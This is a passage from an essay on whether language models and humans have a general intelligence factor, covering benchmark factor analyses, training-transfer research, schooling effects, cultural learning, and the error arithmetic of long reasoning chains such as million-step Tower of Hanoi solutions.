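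Researchers have therefore looked for a positive manifold among machines, treating language models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Many were slight variants of one another, so they removed near-duplicates by comparing scores and names, which left 591. The models' scores on twelve tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance, compared with the 40 to 50 per cent they give for people.

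They suggest that the factor is stronger partly because the models' tests were more reliable. A model can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired, so chance affects its score less. The battery was also narrower than a good human one, with no spatial tests. They avoid calling the factor intelligence because the scores may reflect what the models have already learned. *Defining Intelligence*, which Gignac co-wrote, calls this "artificial achievement."

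Krakauer asked whether the factor changes as the technology changes. He collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though 58 per cent of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). One component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance.

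He also divided the models by release date and analysed each group separately, leaving out GPQA Diamond so that he could include 22 models:

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Variance on one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

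The last group includes the early reasoning models. Krakauer thinks general ability peaked when every developer was training larger networks on more text, and began to split when some models started to reason at length or use tools. A possible second component separates deep search, as in competition mathematics, from broad recall.

The groups are far too small to establish this. Krakauer says he can't confirm the second factor because four models on four benchmarks are too few to test it. Even with seven models, a correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.96. Correlations can also fall on old benchmarks even if the models haven't become more specialised, because when every model in a group gets nearly all the questions right, small chance differences decide their order. When Krakauer kept all the models in one sample and added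 new ones in order of release, the first component never explained less than 90 per cent of the variance on the same four benchmarks.

His claim that models trade one ability for another needs similar caution. After removing the general component from the five-benchmark scores, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But if you subtract a pupil's average mark from each of their five marks, the remainders must add up to zero, so some can be positive only if others are negative. Five equally variable remainders will correlate at −0.25 on average whether or not there is any trade-off. The individual correlations are more interesting than the average. Competition mathematics correlates positively with graduate science (0.59), as does school arithmetic with programming (0.53), while arithmetic and graduate science correlate negatively (−0.80).

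Larger analyses from 2026 mostly find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75 per cent of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70 per cent. However, parallel analysis, a standard check that keeps only factors larger than random data would usually produce, allows up to three. The number of factors varies with the sample. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an earlier analysis of only 29 models found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, though these correlated with one another.

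*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a public leaderboard from July 2026, long after reasoning models had become common. The data included complete scores on twelve benchmarks for 96 configurations, each of which was one model at one setting for how much it reasons. The first component accounted for 79 per cent of the variance, and parallel analysis kept only one factor. If reasoning models had split general ability in two, a sample of this size would have been much more likely to show it than Krakauer's four models.

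Zhu also tried to predict scores on each of four benchmarks of professional work and tool use from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores predicted 77 per cent of the variance, and three factors predicted 81 per cent. This improvement reversed with a different family of prediction methods, so it is modest evidence that the models have more than one dimension of ability.

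### Why models improve at everything together

Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Release date can produce a similar correlation between language models' abilities. If developers separately improve models' programming and history skills every year, newer models will score higher on both, and the scores will correlate even if neither ability affects the other.

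Krakauer and Zhu both tried to remove this effect. For each benchmark, they estimated the score expected from a model's release date and analysed only how far each model scored above or below it. In Krakauer's data, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations stayed positive. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The uncertainty range for that change runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so release date could have a very large effect or none.

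The adjustment may also remove too much. If newer models have more of some general ability, subtracting the effect of their release date subtracts part of that ability. Zhu acknowledges that the adjustment can't separate real progress from other things that change with time.

It also doesn't account for differences between models released in the same month, since one developer may have trained a larger network on more text than another. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Zhu reports that when Ryan Kearns subtracted the effect of size from scores on another leaderboard, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size could affect every score without being a capacity to reason, much as a harmful mutation could affect all of a person's scores.

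Training data is harder to adjust for because developers seldom publish it. Most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and a larger or cleaner collection has more law, medicine and computer code. A model could learn each subject separately and still improve at all of them together. Developers also work on all the benchmarks they know their customers look at. So we would expect even a very strong general factor under the general-data account, in which an ordinary learning algorithm becomes broadly capable by learning from broad data.

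Developers could test that account by training models of the same size, at the same time, on different mixtures of text. If leaving out most of the mathematics lowered only the mathematics scores, the general factor would probably be a by-product of training every model on many subjects. If it also lowered scores on law and medicine, the models would have learned something from mathematics that they use in other subjects.

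## How far practice, method and culture explain human generality

Psychologists mostly give people extra practice at one thing and test whether they get better at anything else. The opposite experiment, raising children without mathematics to see whether they did worse at history, would be wrong. On the amplification view, practice and good methods should bring large gains, but human breadth also depends on how far methods carry over to other tasks and how much people learn from one another.

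### From seven digits to seventy-nine

Most people can repeat about seven random digits after hearing them once, a number called their digit span. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported that a student with an average memory had raised his digit span to 79. The student, SF, was Faloon. He practised for about an hour at a time, three to five days a week, for a total of more than 230 hours over a year and a half.

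In *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, Chase and Ericsson (1979) describe how SF reached a span of 70 digits. He heard one digit per second. Each list was one digit longer than the last if he had repeated the last one correctly, and one digit shorter if he had made a mistake. At first he rehearsed the sounds, as most people do. On the fifth day he began to treat groups of digits as running times, because he was a good long-distance runner. He remembered 3492 as 3:49.2, close to the world record for the mile. When digits made no sensible time, he turned them into ages or dates, so 893 was a very old man of 89.3, and 1946 was the year after the Second World War ended.

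Even if SF could hold seven groups of four digits, recoding alone would have limited his span to 28. He got stuck earlier, at about 18 digits, because he had trouble keeping more than three or four groups in order. He then planned each list in advance as a set of four-digit groups followed by a set of three-digit groups. When these sets became too long, he tried using the middle one of five groups as a peg, which didn't work, and then divided the sets into smaller ones. He ended up with a structure like an essay outline, with running times and ages arranged under headings and subheadings.

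Two other people show how much the outline mattered. One practised for about a hundred hours and invented an elaborate code, in which 9365342 was 3 September 1965 at 3:42 p.m. But she grouped the digits as they came, without planning an outline to put them in. She stalled at about 18 digits and eventually gave up. Chase and Ericsson taught SF's system to the other, who was also a runner. After about 75 hours he was ahead of where SF had been at the same stage. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* reports that two more young adults with ordinary memories learned to repeat lists of 80 to 90 digits after instruction based on the same theory.

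After SF had practiced with digits for three months, the experimenters also tested him on letters, and his span was about six consonants. Chase and Ericsson conclude that his short-term memory never grew and could still hold only three or four groups. He had learned to store digits quickly in long-term memory, and his knowledge of running times didn't help him remember consonants.

This is a clear case of amplification, in which a narrow skill, a method and a lot of practice increased an ordinary ability elevenfold, and we can see how each part contributed. But SF did not become more generally capable, since he could repeat 79 digits but only six letters. Another runner learned his method easily, yet it did not help SF himself with letters. The experiment also leaves open why SF thought of the outline and the woman who used dates did not, though she practised for about as long as he had needed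 to find it.

### Practice seldom carries over

In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth published the first well-known tests of whether practice at one task improves performance on others. In one test, people practised estimating the areas of small paper rectangles until they were much better at it. Their estimates for larger rectangles and other shapes improved too, but only about a third to a half as much. The researchers concluded that practice at one task helps with another to the extent that the two share elements. On this theory, as *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* explains, learning geometry may often help with calculus, but far transfer, between tasks with little in common, should be rare.

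Chess may be an exception, since people who play it score about half a standard deviation higher on cognitive tests than people who don't. That would put the average player at roughly the 69th percentile of non-players. But people who already score higher may be more likely to play chess. To test whether chess itself makes people smarter, researchers have to teach it to some children and compare them with others.

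Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled experiments of this kind on chess, music and working-memory training. Chess lessons seemed to help, with an average gain of 0.34 standard deviations overall and 0.38 in mathematics. But most of the studies compared the children who had lessons with children who had nothing extra. Children may try harder on a test simply because somebody has taken an interest in them or given them something new to do. A better study gives the comparison group another activity, and only one of the chess studies did so. It found a gain of 0.10. There were many more studies of music and working memory, and the type of comparison made a large difference to the average gain:

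| Training and test | Compared with no extra activity | Compared with another activity |
|---|---|---|
| Music, tested on other abilities and school subjects | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory, tested on other abilities and school subjects | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory, tested on other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The gain on other memory tasks is real and would move an average child to about the 67th percentile, but the gains on everything else almost disappear when the comparison is fair.

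Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, pooled the meta-analyses themselves, which covered almost 22,000 people and included video games and exercise games. The average far transfer was 0.12 standard deviations before correction. It fell to 0.00 when they used only studies with an active comparison group and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The corrected figure was 0.00 for working-memory training in adults, from 27 samples, and 0.01 for chess, from only three.

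Many researchers in the field disagree. In 2019 a group of 48 of them argued that different kinds of training should have different effects, so an average over all of them means little. Gobet and Sala reply that they looked for such differences in far transfer and found no more variation than chance would produce. They borrow an example in which 30 imaginary studies of about 40 people each find correlations from −0.10 to 0.56, though the true value is 0.33 in every one. With samples that small, some studies will show encouraging results by chance. *Training Willpower* reports a slightly more hopeful result, with four of 16 meta-analyses finding significant far transfer, but its definition of far transfer includes improvement on closely related abilities, such as resisting a distracting word after memory training.

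These results count against a general mental power that grows with any hard mental exercise, but not against a distinct capacity that is more or less fixed, as adult height is. They are also consistent with the direct effects of about 6 per cent that the mutualism model needs. If training raises memory by 0.45 standard deviations, an effect of that size would raise another ability by about 0.03. Sala and Gobet's estimate for working memory was 0.05, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.15, which is too wide to distinguish an effect of 0.03 from zero.

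The amplification view therefore needs either a great many separate skills or some methods that travel better than memory training does.

### A method that comes to mind only with a hint

Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied how people transfer a method from one problem to another, using a problem from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The best answer is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so they are strong only where they meet. About one student in ten thinks of this unaided.

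Gick and Holyoak (1980, 1983) gave students a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined, and a whole army would set off the mines but a small group of soldiers would not. The general sends a small group down each road, and they all arrive together. Only about 30 per cent of students who had just read this story solved the tumour problem without a hint. When the experimenters suggested that the story might help, about 75 per cent did.

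So nearly half of the students had a suitable method in memory and could apply it, but did not think of it when the problem was about a tumour rather than a fortress. Like Wason's card task, this suggests that people choose methods by familiar content, as the amplification view holds.

But once the students had the hint, most of them matched the army with the rays, the roads with the directions and the mines with the healthy tissue, without any practice. SF had nothing in his running times to match consonants with. People can evidently apply a method to a very different problem when somebody tells them where to look, and a list of narrow skills doesn't readily explain that part of the result.

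People can also get better at noticing analogies. In the 1983 experiments, some students read two stories with the same solution and described how they were alike. Nearly half then solved the tumour problem without a hint, compared with about a fifth of those who had read one such story and an irrelevant one. Comparing the stories seems to have given them a general idea of converging forces that wasn't tied to armies or medicine.

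### Rules that travel

That suggests teaching the general rule directly. Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett (1986) did this with the law of large numbers, the principle that a large sample is a better guide than a small one. They asked people about everyday situations, such as why a restaurant might disappoint someone whose first meal there was superb. Untrained people used statistical reasoning in 42 per cent of their answers, compared with 64 per cent for people who had first had a short lesson explaining the rule with worked examples.

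In a second experiment, nothing hinted that statistics was relevant. Callers phoned students on a statistics course and said they were doing a survey about sport. One question was why baseball's best new player usually does less well in his second season. One explanation is that an outstanding first season usually includes some luck. At the start of the term, 16 per cent of students gave an answer like this, and at the end 37 per cent did.

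Most of the trained students still missed it, and over time people's use of the rule becomes partly tied to the subject in which they learned it. Fong and Nisbett taught the rule with examples from either sport or ability testing, and at first people used it equally well in both. Two weeks later they did better in the subject they had practised, though they still beat untrained people in the other.

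Longer courses provide similar evidence. Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Nisbett reported in 1988 that two years of graduate study in psychology improved students' statistical reasoning about everyday problems by about 70 per cent, while chemistry students hardly improved. Psychologists have to deal with messy samples of people far more often than chemists do. Alan Schoenfeld (1979) taught seven science and mathematics students to solve the same set of mathematical problems, and gave four of them a list of five strategies, such as trying a simpler case, with regular reminders to consult it. Those four did better on new problems than the other three. Seven students are too few to establish much, but the reminders probably helped in the same way as Gick and Holyoak's hint.

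Sala and Gobet's meta-analyses don't fully support their conclusion that schools should teach subjects rather than general problem-solving. The chess and memory training they studied was supposed to strengthen an ability that would help with everything, whereas lessons in statistics teach a rule that applies wherever there are samples. Even Thorndike and Woodworth's theory allows such a rule to transfer between problems, if the element they share can be as abstract as a small sample. The amplification view needs such methods, and they exist, though each covers a limited range of problems and people often forget to use it.

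### What a year of school adds

School teaches hundreds of such rules, along with a great many facts. People who stay at school longer have higher IQs, but this could be because clever pupils stay longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, therefore pooled only studies that tried to separate the two explanations, with more than 600,000 participants altogether. The studies used three designs:

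- Some compared people who had the same test score as children but spent different lengths of time in education. Each extra year went with 1.2 more IQ points.
- Others used changes in the law. Norway, for example, added two years of compulsory schooling at different times in different places. In studies like this, a year added 2.1 points.
- The rest used the birthday that decides when a child starts school, which separates children of almost the same age by a whole year of lessons. A year added 5.2 points.

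An IQ point is a fifteenth of a standard deviation, so these effects are 0.08, 0.14 and 0.35 standard deviations for a single year. They are larger than any that remained after Gobet and Sala's corrections, although a school year is far longer than a typical training programme.

The middle figure is the most reliable of the three, because pupils did not choose when the law changed. The gain also lasts, since it was no smaller in people tested at about 70 than in those tested at 18. The largest figure depends on assumptions about how much children's scores would have risen with age alone, and no study had followed those children into adulthood. The smallest may still be too high. Childhood test scores partly reflect luck, so among people with the same score, those who went on to university were probably already a little abler. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting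 for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, corrected for this in a British study of people born in 1970, and also for a crude adult test with only 23 possible scores. The effect of a year of higher education fell to 0.4 points.

School raises test scores partly by teaching what the tests ask. In the birthday studies, a year of school added 6.2 points on tests of subjects such as reading and arithmetic, and 3.8 points on other tests. But the changes in the law also raised scores on fluid tests, such as those of reasoning and memory, by 2.3 points. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that pupils may learn better strategies and test-taking skills, or that the demands of school may strengthen the underlying abilities.

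Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tested whether education raises general intelligence (g) or only particular skills. They had data on 1,091 people in Scotland, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at 11 and all of whom took ten cognitive tests at about 70. They compared three statistical models. In the first, education raised g, which raised all the scores. In the second, it raised g and also a few particular scores. In the third, it raised particular scores but not g. The third model fitted best. In it, education was directly linked to scores on seven of the ten tests, most strongly to memory for a story. It had no link with the other three, all of which measured how much people can hold in mind at once, which SF's practice hadn't increased either.

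A later study, *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022), seems to contradict this. Among 6,567 American children aged nine to eleven, a year of school added 0.22 standard deviations to scores that depend on knowledge, and 0.14 each to fluid intelligence, working memory (measured by a single task) and g. But the researchers calculated each child's g from the test scores, so it would also rise if school improved several separate skills. They didn't compare models as the Scottish study did. That study, however, relied on people's memories of how long they had been at school, and had no change in the law to rule out other causes. It is still uncertain whether school improves one general ability or several separate skills.

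Either result fits the amplification view reasonably well. If schooling has only specific effects, then years of varied lessons make people better at a wide range of tasks without increasing any general power. If the effects include working memory, then school also improves focus, which pupils certainly practise throughout the day. A defender of a distinct capacity can answer that pupils must already have one to learn so many subjects from the same few teachers. Testing that answer would require learners who lack the capacity.

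### Toddlers and apes

Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved finding hidden rewards, judging quantities and using tools. The social tasks involved copying a solution, following a gaze or a pointing finger, and working out what someone was trying to do.

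On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right, and the orangutans 63 per cent. On the social tasks, the children got about 74 per cent, the chimpanzees 36 and the orangutans 33. In one social task, an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube with something inside. The children copied her, while the apes tended to pull at the tube or bite it.

If humans differed from other apes mainly in general reasoning, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task. They had no advantage with hidden rewards and tools, even though a two-year-old's brain is already more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's. Their advantage was in learning from other people, a fairly specialised ability, which is consistent with the specialisation view.

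The comparison was not entirely fair. Frans de Waal and others pointed out in 2008 that a human experimenter tested both groups, so only the children were tested by a member of their own species. This matters most for the social tasks, which were the ones where the groups differed. The children were also very young. Victoria Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues reported in 2014 that children and apes did about equally well on physical tasks at age two, but by four the children were ahead and the apes had not improved.

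This order is what we would expect if children first become good at learning from others and then learn about the physical world partly through them. But a general capacity that matures at age three would produce the same order. One way to separate the explanations is to raise an ape among people. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, with their baby son, Donald. Gua was quicker at many things at first, but after nine months she had not learned to say any words, and Donald had begun to imitate her barks. One chimpanzee is weak evidence, but later attempts to raise apes in human homes didn't produce a general learner either. So human culture is not enough unless the learner has some capacity to absorb it.

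### Knowledge that nobody worked out alone

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that this readiness to learn from others, and the knowledge people have accumulated through it, explain most of what looks like individual cleverness. His evidence includes explorers who lost contact with people who knew how to survive in the area. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills died beside Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The two explorers had been eating nardoo, a local fern, without knowing how to prepare it safely. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

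A better example is manioc, a root containing compounds that release cyanide. In the Colombian Amazon, Tukanoan women scrape and grate it, wash it to separate the fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the rest for two days before baking it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but the remaining poison causes harm over years. An intelligent cook who tested each step by leaving it out would conclude that most of them were a waste of time, and would slowly poison her family. When the Portuguese took manioc to Africa, they didn't take the whole procedure, and cyanide poisoning from it is still a problem there centuries later.

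In this case, copying faithfully works better than thinking for yourself. The case also shows a flaw in a simple picture of iteration, because the cook's verifier, her sense of taste, passes food that is still poisonous, just as casting out nines passed 658.

Henrich needs large, connected populations to build up such knowledge, because people copy imperfectly. In a model he published in 2004, everybody tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α, but copies vary, with a spread β, and a few turn out better. With $N$ people learning, the average level of skill changes in each generation by

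$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

The first term is the skill lost in copying. The second is the gain from the luckiest or cleverest learner, who is likely to be further ahead in a larger group. Skill grows only if $N$ is more than $e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$. If α is seven times β, about 620 people are enough. For a harder skill, with α nine times β, the group needs about 4,550. A smaller population gradually loses the skill, even though its members are just as intelligent.

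Henrich's example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than ten thousand years ago, isolating perhaps four thousand people. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had much simpler tools than the people across the strait, and lacked bone tools, fishing nets and fitted winter clothing. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish bones in older Tasmanian sites, but both disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Henrich infers that the population was too small to keep up the more difficult skills.

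Other anthropologists have strongly disputed this. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for the food they lived on, and that differences between hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on environment than on population size. The Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because seals and shellfish were a better use of their time. Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues argued in 2016 that the archaeological evidence of lost skills is poor, and that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, whereas the model assumes they learn from the best expert available. But Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that among ten island societies in the Pacific, those with more people had more kinds of fishing tools and more complicated ones.

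Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that population size controls technology, but Henrich's wider claim doesn't depend on that case. The examples of manioc and the explorers show that capable adults can fail to work out in months, or in a lifetime, what their neighbours learned as children.

### Where good ideas come from

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth accepts that people copy each other but doesn't think trial, error and copying can explain where the good ideas came from. There are so many possible ideas, nearly all of them useless, that a society trying them at random would almost never find one worth copying. So people must have some way of picking out promising ideas before trying them, and this ability looks like general intelligence.

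Suppose a cook can do or omit each of twenty steps when preparing a root. That gives about a million procedures, even if the order doesn't matter. Ten thousand households, each trying a new one every year, would need a century to go through them. The search would be harder in practice because the effects of manioc take years to appear. Designing a bow, let alone an aircraft, is a far larger problem than choosing among twenty optional steps.

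The argument is much weaker if improvements come one at a time. If each step removes a little more poison and people can tell, a village can add the steps separately and needs only twenty comparisons. Natural selection built the eye in roughly this way, through copying and accidental change, without foresight. So the size of the space doesn't by itself show that intelligence must be searching it. The need for intelligence depends on whether each small step towards a good idea is noticeably better than the last.

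In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues had people adjust weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Each person had five tries, then passed their last two settings and results to the next person in a chain. The wheels got faster along the chains, but later people understood the physics no better than the first. This supports Henrich's view that technology can improve without better understanding. But the wheel had only four weights to move, and every try gave an immediate, exact score. The people who invented writing or the germ theory of disease had many more options to consider and no such feedback.

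The speed of cultural change also supports Wentworth's view. Farming began about ten thousand years ago, or four hundred human generations, which is too little time for blind genetic evolution to do much. Culture is faster partly because people can change an idea many times in one life and pass it to strangers. But that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because people often know what they are trying to improve and choose changes for a reason. SF, for example, tried only a handful of arrangements before he found his outline.

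Whatever Wentworth is looking for would fit within the spread, β, in Henrich's equation, which covers every way a learner might do better than the person they copy, whether by a lucky slip or a clever idea. With α at 9 and β at 1, a society needs about 4,550 people to keep a skill. If β rises to 1.5, it needs about 230. A modest ability to guess better than chance would therefore greatly increase what a population could build up, though no one person would look especially brilliant.

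The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby would object to calling that ability general. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015), he argues that a program that makes a mind intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others, so there can be no master algorithm, and that minds are bundles of "idiot savants". A bundle still needs a way to select among its programs. In his account, natural selection provided one by testing whole bundles over many generations. But manioc, radiation and mined roads are too new for natural selection to have tested which of our programs to use on them.

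Culture can supply most of the methods, and practice can make people fast and reliable at them, but somebody still has to guess that a method from one subject might work in another, or think of one that nobody has used. This is the best remaining reason to believe in a distinct capacity, though a smaller one than Yudkowsky describes. The students who failed to solve the tumour problem show that people are bad at making such guesses. But if one person in ten finds an answer unaided and the other nine can understand it when they hear it, a group whose members talk to each other will soon have the answer, and their children will be able to learn it at school.

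## When small steps add up and when errors do

The amplification view relies on iteration to turn fallible steps into reliable work, so it matters when repeated attempts help and when they do harm. If each student in a class of thirty has a one in ten chance of thinking of the converging rays, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of them will. But if they all voted before anyone had explained an idea, a more popular wrong answer could easily win.

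### The arithmetic of a long chain

Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, one mistake ruins the result, and each step goes right with probability $p$ whatever happened earlier. The chance of finishing correctly is $p^n$. At 99 per cent accuracy, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37 per cent of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. An even chance of completing a million steps requires an error rate of about one in 1.4 million steps.

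Checking makes longer chains possible. If a check catches nine mistakes in ten and you redo those steps, the error rate falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, and a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. At 1,000 steps, the success rate falls back to about 36 per cent. Repeating the same check doesn't help, because it misses the same mistakes each time. For example, casting out nines always passes 658.

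Independent attempts at each step can do much better. Suppose a step has two possible answers, and you keep trying until one of them has come up $k$ times more often than the other. If $k$ is 2, the attempts might go right, wrong, right, right, which has a probability of $p^3(1-p)$. Swapping every result gives a run that ends with the wrong answer ahead, with a probability of $(1-p)^3p$. The first run is $(p/(1-p))^2$ times as likely as the second. Every run that ends correctly has a mirror image like this, and for a lead of $k$ the ratio is always $(p/(1-p))^k$. The chance of settling on the wrong answer is therefore

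$$\text{error per step} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k}$$

| Lead required (k) | Error per step when p = 0.9 | Chance of a million correct steps when p = 0.9 | Error per step when p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | practically none | 60% |
| 3 | 1 in 730 | practically none | 77% |
| 6 | 1 in 531,442 | 15% | 92% |
| 9 | 1 in 387 million | 99.7% | 97% |

At 90 per cent accuracy, reaching a lead of nine takes about eleven attempts per step on average. Raising the lead to twelve would be enough for a billion steps. But if attempts are right less than half the time, the same procedure makes errors more likely, and they become nearly certain as the required lead grows.

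If repeated attempts at a question are put to a vote and there are more than two possible answers, the right answer can win with less than half the votes, as long as each wrong answer gets fewer. A reliable verifier can pick out the right answer even when it is rare. If one attempt in ten is right, 44 independent attempts give a 99 per cent chance of finding a right answer.

So the task has to divide into steps small enough to get right fairly often, and a vote or a verifier has to be able to identify the right answer. Mistakes on repeated attempts also have to be largely independent. Suppose just one of the million steps is misleading, and attempts at it are right only 40 per cent of the time. A vote that requires a lead of nine then gets that step right about 2.5 per cent of the time, which lowers the chance of completing the whole chain from 99.7 per cent to about 2.5 per cent.

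### Puzzles that defeat reasoning models

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested language models on four puzzles that can be made steadily longer, including the Tower of Hanoi. It compared reasoning models with similar models that answer without long reasoning, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles. The reasoning models were ahead on harder ones, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest. Models usually solved the Tower of Hanoi with up to five or six disks, but their success rate collapsed beyond that. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so six disks need 63 moves and ten need 1,023.

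The models had to find a strategy themselves and list every move. When the researchers put the strategy in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same point, so finding it wasn't the main obstacle. The models also seem to have become less accurate as the chain of moves grew, since a constant error rate doesn't fully explain the collapse. At a constant error rate per move, a model that completes six disks 90 per cent of the time would still complete ten disks about 18 per cent of the time.

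The best-known reply is *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen published and the language model Claude Opus mostly wrote. It makes three main objections: the models may have run out of room to write their answers, some of the puzzles had no solution, and a solution's length is a poor measure of how hard it is to find.

The first objection is weak for the sizes at which models began to fail. The Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves. If each move takes ten tokens to write, the solution takes about 2,500 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. The second objection is correct, because the larger versions of one puzzle, in which people cross a river in a small boat, were impossible. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found later in 2025 that reasoning models easily solved large versions that did have solutions. They also had models solve the Tower of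 Hanoi a few moves at a time, and the models still had trouble at around eight disks.

The third objection is also right. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but a short rule generates all of them. Models could write a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, so they knew the method but failed when they had to list the moves themselves. On the amplification view, a lack of focus should produce this kind of failure. A person who had to recite a thousand moves without a mistake would probably fail too, and would do better to write the program.

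### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how well language models execute a task when they are given both the plan and the knowledge it requires. They gave the models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn they told the model which words to look up, and it had to add the numbers to a running total. Most models did the first step perfectly, but even the best of the ordinary models in the main comparison was wrong more than half the time within 15 turns.

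The researchers then altered the record of earlier turns so that it contained more or fewer mistakes. Models made more new mistakes when the record already contained some. Mistakes in such a chain are therefore not independent, and $p^n$ is too optimistic because $p$ falls after the first mistake. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models did not. GPT-5, the best of these, could do more than a thousand steps before giving an answer.

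The paper's title refers to a more encouraging consequence of the same arithmetic. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it lengthens the chain that a model completes half the time from 69 steps to 693. A modest improvement in a narrow skill can therefore look like a new ability on a long task. This helps the amplification view, because a sudden gain on long tasks need not mean that a model has acquired a general capacity.

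### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Their harness made fresh calls to the model for every move. Each call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. Each answer counted as a vote, and the harness accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other.

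The model made a mistake about once in a thousand attempts. At that rate, the voting formula gives about a 35 per cent chance of completing the puzzle with a lead of two votes and about a 99.9 per cent chance with a lead of three, which is why three was enough.

Fresh calls also avoid the problem that Sinha and colleagues found, because the model never sees its earlier mistakes. *LEAD* (2026) gives the same reason for running each step of a puzzle in isolation. But a model given only the current position can't detect that an earlier move was wrong, so the vote has to catch every mistake immediately.

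To make errors more independent, the researchers threw away any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these often came from reasoning that had gone wrong. Long answers were wrong about a tenth of the time. When the researchers kept the long and misformatted answers, the first two votes on a step were both wrong much more often than independent errors would produce. Even after they discarded these answers, one step took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

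Small steps were essential too. If each call had to produce many moves, two calls would count as votes for the same answer only if their whole sequences matched, and correct sequences would be rare. By the researchers' cost formula, with an error rate of 1 per cent, a million-step task would be more than ten thousand times as expensive with a thousand moves per call as with one.

However, the researchers had already done the part that a distinct capacity is supposed to explain, by deciding that a step was one move and writing the strategy into the prompt. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk, so a model following it never has to plan. Meyerson and colleagues say they were testing execution, not insight. They add that models most often suggest this strategy when nobody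 gives them one, but it is also a standard solution to a famous puzzle.

In a preliminary experiment, they had models propose ways to divide a problem and vote on the proposals, and reported promising results on multiplying large numbers. This is closer to what the amplification view needs. But a vote finds a good division only if models suggest it more often than any bad one. That is likely for multiplication, which schools teach. The student who thinks of converging rays may be outvoted, so recognizing that idea would take a verifier instead of a vote.

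### Time horizons and half-lives

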